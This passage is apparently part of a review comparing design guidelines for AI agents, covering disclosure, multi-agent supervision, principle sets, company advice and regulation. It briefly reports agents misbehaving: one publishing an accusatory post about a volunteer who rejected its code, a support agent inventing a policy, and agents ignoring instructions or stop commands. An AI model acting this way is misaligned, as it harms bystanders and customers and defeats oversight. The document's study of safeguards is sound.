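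Designers can also consider the effects on bystanders when they measure success. In the clinic scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues gave an agent credit for fitting in an urgent patient only if the person who lost the appointment got a new one. By that standard, Andrew's agent would have failed even if it had secured his class. User ratings would miss such failures because they don't include the person who lost out.

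Bystanders can suffer in other ways. Wang and colleagues describe a volunteer who rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. In another case, Amazon's software created listings for independent shops without their knowledge, some with the wrong prices and stock.

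### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The volunteer knew he was dealing with an AI, but people don't always know. A bot built on GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers upvoted its comments as though a person had written them, until an engineer identified it. Linear's newer *Agent Interaction Guidelines (AIG)* bring back the disclosure rule that the 2019 team had dropped. They require agents to disclose at all times that they are agents, and Linear marks agents with a small badge in its own project software.

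Labelling an agent as AI gives people only part of the information they need. Cursor's support agent, which signed its messages "Sam", told customers that a login fault resulted from a policy limiting them to one device. No such policy existed, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. An "AI" label might have made them more sceptical, but the message came through the company's official support channel, so they had good reason to treat it as Cursor's position. They needed to know whether the agent had the authority to state a policy, and how to reach someone who did.

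An agent that emails a museum should therefore disclose whom it represents and what it may agree to, as well as the fact that it is software. It can do this in one sentence, such as "I am an AI agent booking for a family of four, and a parent must approve any payment." The museum then knows not to treat a provisional yes as a sale.

Disclosure can conflict with privacy, as with the person who wanted to avoid a visitor. An agent can say that it is an agent without naming the person it acts for, and that should be enough for a simple question about opening hours. If it makes a booking or a complaint, the other side needs to know who is responsible for it. Experiments with people who receive agents' messages could test whether they notice these disclosures or act differently after reading them, but most of the research has recruited the people who send the agents out.

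### Supervising several agents at once

A user with several agents faces a smaller version of the manager's job. Designers have proposed a few patterns for it, with uneven evidence.

| Pattern | With the museum trip | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Status board | One screen shows that the ticket agent is waiting and the train agent has finished | Most users in the small Magentic-UI study understood its markers |
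| Message history with rewind | The parent returns to the point where "not before ten" disappeared | Developers liked Epperson and colleagues' version, but two of eight fixed the result |
| Shared queue of requests | Questions from all the agents arrive in one list | No direct test in these studies |
| Escalation to one person | Every agent reports problems to the same parent | Srinivasan and colleagues tested it only with a manager agent, and it did not close the gap |
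| Named lead for the whole result | One agent checks the full order before payment | It helped in teams with a shared goal, but not with joint food orders |

A status board shows whether each agent is working, so the user doesn't have to open them one by one. But it doesn't show whether their work fits together. For example, three agents planning a family outing can all display "finished" even though the train arrives an hour after the museum slot. The board would be more useful if it also showed the shared constraints, such as the day and the budget, and which agent had last changed them.

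With a single queue, a parent doesn't have to look in four places for questions, but approval fatigue sets in sooner. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands once they had answered 50 requests. Four agents that each send 15 requests in an afternoon would together pass that point before the afternoon is over. The queue should at least put payments and other irreversible actions first, and show which agent is asking and what it has already committed the family to.

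A less obvious weakness of escalation is that an agent can report a problem only after noticing it. In the sepsis experiment, for example, many teams never ran the finished software. A parent who has asked to hear about anything unusual may take an afternoon without messages as good news, but it could equally mean that no agent considered the tickets, the train and the lunch together.

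## New sets of guidelines written for agents

The 2019 guidelines give a designer no reason to have one agent check the tickets, the train and the lunch together. Researchers and companies have since written several sets of guidelines for agents. Some based theirs on published studies and asked people to try them out, while others gave little explanation of where their advice came from. Nearly all the new rules sound sensible, so when two conflict, knowing how each was developed can give readers a reason to prefer one.

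### Fourteen principles from 106 papers

Zhu and colleagues based their guidelines on published research. In April 2026 they searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers, for studies of agents and their users published since 2019. They found 216 papers and kept the 106 that dealt directly with interaction and had evidence for their claims. They grouped the findings into themes and produced 14 principles, arranged in four stages like the 2019 list. The last column gives one finding they cite for each principle.

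| Stage | Principle | A finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations | Too much trust before a joint task can lead to disaster when the agent errs |
| | 2. Calibrate anthropomorphism (human likeness) to task and context | Several users of a productivity agent thought a human-like appearance unnecessary |
| | 3. Establish clear relational framing | People need time to learn what an agent is for before it acts unprompted |
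| During interaction | 4. Negotiate shared control | People trusted an agent less when it had more autonomy over moral decisions |
| | 5. Make intent transparent | Explanations improved people's performance, most of all with complex systems |
| | 6. Use appropriate social cues | Warmth made agents more desirable teammates, although competence predicted results better |
| | 7. Manage proactive initiative | People had little patience with interruptions that were not urgent |
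| Over time | 8. Adapt to user state dynamically | Earlier interactions predicted people's trust better than personality surveys did |
| | 9. Capture user goals and values in memory | Users could tell when an agent stored their values and not only their actions |
| | 10. Actively prevent unhealthy dependency | Users valued an emotional connection but feared relying on it too much |
| | 11. Maintain behavioral consistency | People coped better with predictable errors than with random ones |
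| When things go wrong | 12. Support shared repair | People preferred to share the work of clearing up misunderstandings with a chatbot |
| | 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | Failing to act harmed trust less than acting wrongly |
| | 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | An explanation together with an expression of regret worked best |

These principles go beyond the 2019 list mainly by treating the relationship between a person and an agent as something that develops over months. They cover delegated work less thoroughly. Principle 4 requires a way to override the agent at any point, which would include a stop button, but none of the 14 requires consent before a payment, limits on what an agent can access, or a way to undo what it did.

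The search may explain part of this gap, because it returned only papers with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. The papers on Cocoa and Magentic-UI, which tested shared plans, have neither in their titles, so the search could not have found them. The most common specific topic among the 106 papers was negotiation, with 14 papers.

Many of the studies also predate agents built on language models and involve robots, scripted chatbots and virtual characters, including one meant to help teenagers with autism practise conversation. Zhu and colleagues' argument that such findings outlast the technology is more convincing for some principles than for others. People probably dislike pointless interruptions as much as they did in 2021. Principle 12, however, rests mainly on one study of who should adapt when a chatbot does not recognise a phrase, a problem that language models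 have largely removed. It is unclear what "shared repair" should mean when an agent has bought tickets for the wrong day, and it could mean that the parent has to phone the museum.

### A trial on nine products

Three of the four researchers then used the principles for a heuristic evaluation of nine products. They spent about an hour and a half on each product, first as new users and then as returning ones. They rated each principle that applied from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed).

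ChatGPT had the highest average score (+1.14), followed by Claude's chat product (+0.64) and Claude Code (+0.43). Four products had negative averages: the mental health chatbot Ash (−0.20), the personal finance agent Pine AI (−0.25), the research search engine Consensus (−0.31) and Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters (−0.36). The products did worst on preventing unhealthy dependency, where they averaged −1.22. Most also failed to make clear at the start what kind of relationship they offered (−0.67).

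The people who wrote the principles also rated the products, and the published chart gives only one evaluator's rating for each product and principle. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a second evaluator would have agreed. Nielsen and Molich found that evaluators working alone miss many problems. The gap between ChatGPT and Claude is exactly half a point, which an evaluator could have produced by rating half a step more generously throughout.

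Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive and high-stakes settings follow the principles least. This is plausible for companion and mental health products, but the sample had only one of each, and the group also includes a search engine for research papers, which fits it poorly. The low score for dependency is more informative because it averages nine products, but an evaluator cannot observe dependency developing in 90 minutes and can only look for features that might encourage it, such as flattery.

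Principle 13, on tailoring recovery to the type of failure, applied to only four of the nine products, because evaluators rarely see an agent recover from a failure unless they deliberately cause one. This is a serious limitation for a list meant for agents, whose failures matter most. The researchers call the trial an early demonstration. It shows that evaluators can use the principles to find faults in products, but not that fixing those faults would help users.

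### Guidelines for the people around the agent

Most guidelines tell designers how the AI should behave. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the people who work with agents built on large language models (LLMs). The researchers began with a workshop in which 15 academic experts watched a video of Operator and turned older guidelines, including the 2019 list, into requirements for a better agent. The experts noticed that the older guidelines contained little about how the human partner should adapt.

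The team combined the workshop's ideas with 481 recommendations from 93 papers on how people work with language models. After another test, the team settled on 24 guidelines for four audiences.

| Audience | One of its guidelines |
|---|---|
| The agent | Maintain straightforward action-oriented communication |
| The person working with it | Leverage prompting strategies for output verification |
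| The team designer, who decides how the work is organised | Make LLM agents modular with configurable team structures |
| The organisation | Periodically audit human-LLM teams |

For the test, ten more academics each read about a failure involving a coding, legal, travel or health assistant and considered how the guidelines might have prevented it. The researchers discarded one person's answers because the quality dropped partway through. The other nine generally found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work, but less relevant to travel and health. One of them asked about the travel assistant, "Who is the team here?" A rule about auditing the team might help a law firm whose staff share an agent every day, but it is of little use to a family that buys museum tickets once a year.

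The test also improved the wording. Several guidelines had called for explanations, which the experts worried would make people rely on the agent too much, so the researchers changed "Provide explanations for output verification" to "Provide information for output verification". This change fits Li and colleagues' warning about uninformative explanations.

Yurrita and colleagues suggest training agents to follow the guidelines written for them, or adding those guidelines to the agents' standing instructions. However, an agent can disregard an instruction, as the Replit case showed. The workshop participants had wanted firmer safeguards, including a ban on making payments or modifying files, but none of the 24 guidelines mentions payments or file changes. The closest is a rule to correct agents that stray from the team's goals, which helps only after an agent has strayed.

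Nine academics are too few to show that the guidelines work, and nobody has yet tested them in a real organisation. One participant liked the idea of a database of past failures but doubted that it would work in a real office, because "people tend to write really bad documentation".

### Are principles too vague for engineers?

An engineer could reasonably ask how to build "appropriate social cues". Machine learning researchers improve systems by measuring them, so they have nothing to improve when a principle comes without a measurement. Amershi's team dropped "build trust" from the 2019 list for much the same reason.

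Zhu and colleagues accept that principles alone are not enough, and propose using them to decide what to measure. To assess shared control, a tester could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent's actions. To assess dependency, they could count instances of flattery, exaggerated claims and unclear boundaries, and look for cases where users rely on the agent inappropriately.

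The first proposal works well because a tester can make it precise. For example, the tester could send a stop command at random moments during a hundred ticket purchases and count how many more actions the agent takes each time. The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting emails would fail this test badly. Testers could also take the museum's website offline halfway through a purchase and use principle 13 to rate how the agent recovers. Social cues are harder to measure because what counts as "appropriate" depends on the user and the task, so the engineer's objection still stands for that principle.

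*ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), goes furthest towards measurement. It names six capabilities that users need from an agent: actuation (carrying out tasks), disambiguation, evaluation, personalization, transparency and safety. Each is divided into tiers of increasing difficulty, so that other researchers can build a benchmark for each tier. An agent reaches a tier only if it also does well on all the tiers below it.

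Disambiguation has five tiers. At the first two, an agent recognises requests it cannot carry out. At the third, it notices that "book a flight" lacks necessary details, and at the fourth it asks about the route, time, airline and ticket class. At the fifth, it also asks during the work, for example when the chosen airline's website is down. The scale is useful because several of the question-asking methods described earlier stop at the fourth tier.

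Some of the other scales are less convincing. The highest tier of transparency explains a decision through the inner workings of the neural network, which would help a researcher but be of little use to a parent at the checkout. The highest tier of safety is "guaranteed safety", for example an agent that takes only actions it rates as 99.9% safe. If that rating is accurate and the risks are independent, an errand with 60 actions has about a 6% chance of including an unsafe one (1 − 0.999⁶⁰), so a payment card with a low limit gives a firmer guarantee.

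The framework also treats personalization as the ability to work out what a user means without asking. An agent that scores well on this will interrupt less, but an agent can also avoid interrupting by acting on a wrong guess, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. A benchmark would have to penalise wrong guesses heavily to avoid rewarding such behaviour.

D'Oro and colleagues report no user study, and their tiers describe only what the agent can do. Measuring whether people notice an agent's mistakes requires an experiment with people, like Anthropic's test of permission requests.

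### What companies advise

Company guidelines are shorter and closer to real products, but most come with little evidence. Linear, which makes project-planning software, has six rules and does not explain how it chose them. Besides following the disclosure rule described earlier, an agent must respond instantly when called on, use the platform's normal controls, and show whether it is thinking, waiting, working or finished. It must step back immediately when asked, and return only after a clear signal. A human always keeps final responsibility for the work.

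*Designing Agentic AI Ecosystems and Experiences*, from the German business software company SAP, recommends giving users a single agent to talk to, the company's assistant Joule, and limiting how much they see of its exchanges with other agents. In SAP's own research, reported without sample sizes, participants found dealing with several agents confusing and unnecessary. Almost all of them also took the word "agent" to mean a person, and some expected an "HR agent" to be a member of the human resources team. SAP therefore suggests writing "AI agent", or naming the data source or process instead.

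Microsoft has published several newer documents alongside its 2019 list. Microsoft's *UX design for agents*, to which Saleema Amershi contributed, recommends that users always be able to see what an agent is doing and switch it off. Agents that work in the background need a dashboard, log or similar screen where users can view and control what the agents do. This recommendation addresses the periods of unsupervised work that the stages in the 2019 list left out. Microsoft mentions user research behind the advice but gives no details.

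Microsoft's *Human centered design* stays closer to the older approach. It covers first use, interaction and what happens "when the system is wrong", and its remedies are to regenerate a response, revise the prompt or edit the output. These remedies work well for a draft email but not for one the agent has already sent. The advice is written for agents but still rests on the assumption that a person judges every output. It also has designers consider who else might see or act on an output, which few of the other sets do. According to Microsoft's *Principles for responsible agent design*, its three main principles came from user studies. Microsoft's *Design for agents*, a wider collection for designers, is still preview content and may change.

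Apple's most concrete advice for agents is about security. *Secure your app*, a talk from its 2026 developer conference, explains how the system determines when Siri must ask the user before using an app. Each type of action has a risk rating based on its side effects, so deleting photos rates higher than harmless actions. The system combines this rating with the current state of the device and asks the user if the risk is high. If the user refuses, the action does not run.

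Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools can add a similar check that runs before every tool call and can block it. The check is ordinary code that the model cannot override, a safeguard that Replit's agent lacked. Apple recommends such fixed safeguards as a baseline and warnings in the model's instructions as an extra, because an attacker may find words that override those warnings.

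Other companies' documents have different purposes. IBM's *Carbon for AI* gives designers a visual style that makes AI-generated content stand out, and components for explaining that content. Google Cloud's 54-page "Introduction to Agents" is a technical guide to building agents for production use, according to PPC Land's *Google Cloud releases comprehensive agentic AI framework guideline*. OpenAI's confirmation rule for Operator applies only to that product, not to design in general.

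### Should the law require some of these controls?

Companies can ignore all of this advice or stop following it. Feng and colleagues want governments to require some of the six interface patterns they found in 22 agentic systems. Many products already have visible plans and stop buttons because users like them. But a developer could remove these features for convenience, under pressure from competitors, or because people used the product more without them in a trial.

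Their main argument is that rules about an agent's interface also affect how the agent itself is built. A developer who must provide a working stop button has to build an agent that can stop, and one who must let users edit an agent's memory has to store it in a form that people can read. Such rules have precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to include a way to unsubscribe, and accessibility laws require interfaces that people with disabilities can use.

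Feng and colleagues would begin with the patterns developers have the least reason to adopt voluntarily. They would therefore prioritize an indicator that the sandbox still works over visible thoughts. They would also have government institutes and independent evaluators test whether each control works as intended.

The main case against such laws is that a company can comply without protecting anyone. European privacy law led to widespread consent pop-ups, and a confusingly worded one misled many people in the experiment on manipulative websites. Requiring agents to display their reasoning could fill screens with explanations that don't match their actual reasoning. Requiring them to request approval for every action would produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured. Feng and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend testing how rules affect users, in case a rule backfires. Interface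 rules also do little for people who never see the interface, such as the gym member who lost a place on the waiting list.

The case for regulation is therefore much stronger for some patterns than for others. A stop button is a good candidate because an evaluator can test it and it is useful even if users read nothing until they need it. Visible reasoning is a poor candidate, and the sandbox indicator also seems a doubtful first choice, since few users could interpret it. Requiring developers to test the sandbox itself would protect even people who never look at the indicator.

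Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already imposes a duty of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with suitable interface tools. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, halt it safely with a stop button or similar control, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. The article lets developers choose the design, which avoids some of the problems with mandatory patterns.

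The duty does not cover most everyday agents. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that buys museum tickets would not. The duty also does not apply yet, because an amendment has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### The sets side by side

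The table compares seven sets of guidelines with the safeguards that agentic work requires. "Yes" means that a rule or pattern directly calls for the safeguard, and "partly" means that the rule or pattern covers some of the safeguard or leaves it open to interpretation. The entries are based on the wording of the rules, and a stricter reader would downgrade some of them.

| Need | Zhu and colleagues | Yurrita and colleagues | D'Oro and colleagues | Linear | SAP | Microsoft (*UX design for agents*) | Feng and colleagues |
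|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded authority | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Editable plans | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approval of specific actions | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Working stop controls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible actions | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Checkable results | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
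| Several agents | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Feng and colleagues cover the most ground, probably because they began with products that already plan, act and ask for approval. The sets that came from research papers cover trust, memory and teamwork better. A designer who uses any one set alone will miss something important.

All seven sets include guidelines for letting people see what an agent is doing, and most include some way for people to intervene. Several also include warnings against making agents seem too human. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the sets share sources. Zhu and colleagues took their stages from the 2019 list, Yurrita and colleagues gave that list to their workshop participants, and Amershi worked on both the list and Microsoft's newer principles. Both academic teams also searched the same library.

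The sets of guidelines disagree about how much of agents' activity to show people. Linear wants people to be able to inspect an agent's reasoning, prompts and tool calls, while SAP wants to hide most of what agents tell each other. According to heise online's *Apple Study*, the 20 participants in an Apple study of agents that operate computers preferred transparent agents to more powerful ones whose workings they could not see. But one expert in Yurrita and colleagues' workshop did not want "an explanation for every click".

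A product can avoid much of this conflict by showing a short status and keeping the details one click away, which Linear and SAP both recommend in some form. Messages between agents are harder to handle. In the museum example, one of those messages left out "not before ten", and a parent who cannot open them cannot find out which one. Hiding them by default seems right, but a product should still keep them available.

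Consistency and adaptation also conflict. Zhu and colleagues recommend both, and cite a study in which stricter protocols made an agent more useful but less likeable over repeated encounters. One way to reconcile them is to let an agent update its beliefs about the user but keep its safeguards fixed. For example, it could learn that the family now prefers afternoons and still ask before every payment. None of the sets of guidelines makes this distinction.

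The guidelines conflict on whether an agent that has bought the wrong tickets should apologise. Principle 14 recommends expressing regret along with the explanation, while Microsoft tells designers to avoid emotional or human framing. The study behind principle 14 measured whether trust recovered, but after a wrong purchase it may be better if trust doesn't recover completely. A parent who remains a little suspicious will read the next confirmation request more carefully. A plain account of what went wrong and how to get the money back would mostly satisfy both recommendations.

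SAP and Linear also appear to contradict each other on responsibility. SAP holds the system, not the user, responsible for performance and outcomes, whereas Linear says an agent cannot be accountable. They are probably addressing different problems. SAP wants to spare users from working out which agent to ask, while Linear wants a named person to answer for the result. Neither rule settles who pays when an agent buys non-refundable tickets for the wrong day, and a company could cite Linear's rule to blame a user who had no real chance to stop the purchase.

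The seven sets barely address some needs. None requires that an agent's actions be reversible, or that someone make a backup before the agent starts. Feng and colleagues come closest by asking how a safe rollback might work after a user takes over, but they leave the question open. None of the sets covers how agents with different principals should deal with each other, so the family's agent has no guidance on what to reveal to the museum's agent. None requires access to expire either, so a company could follow every rule in all seven and still sell a ticket agent that keeps the family's card and email login for years after its only errand.
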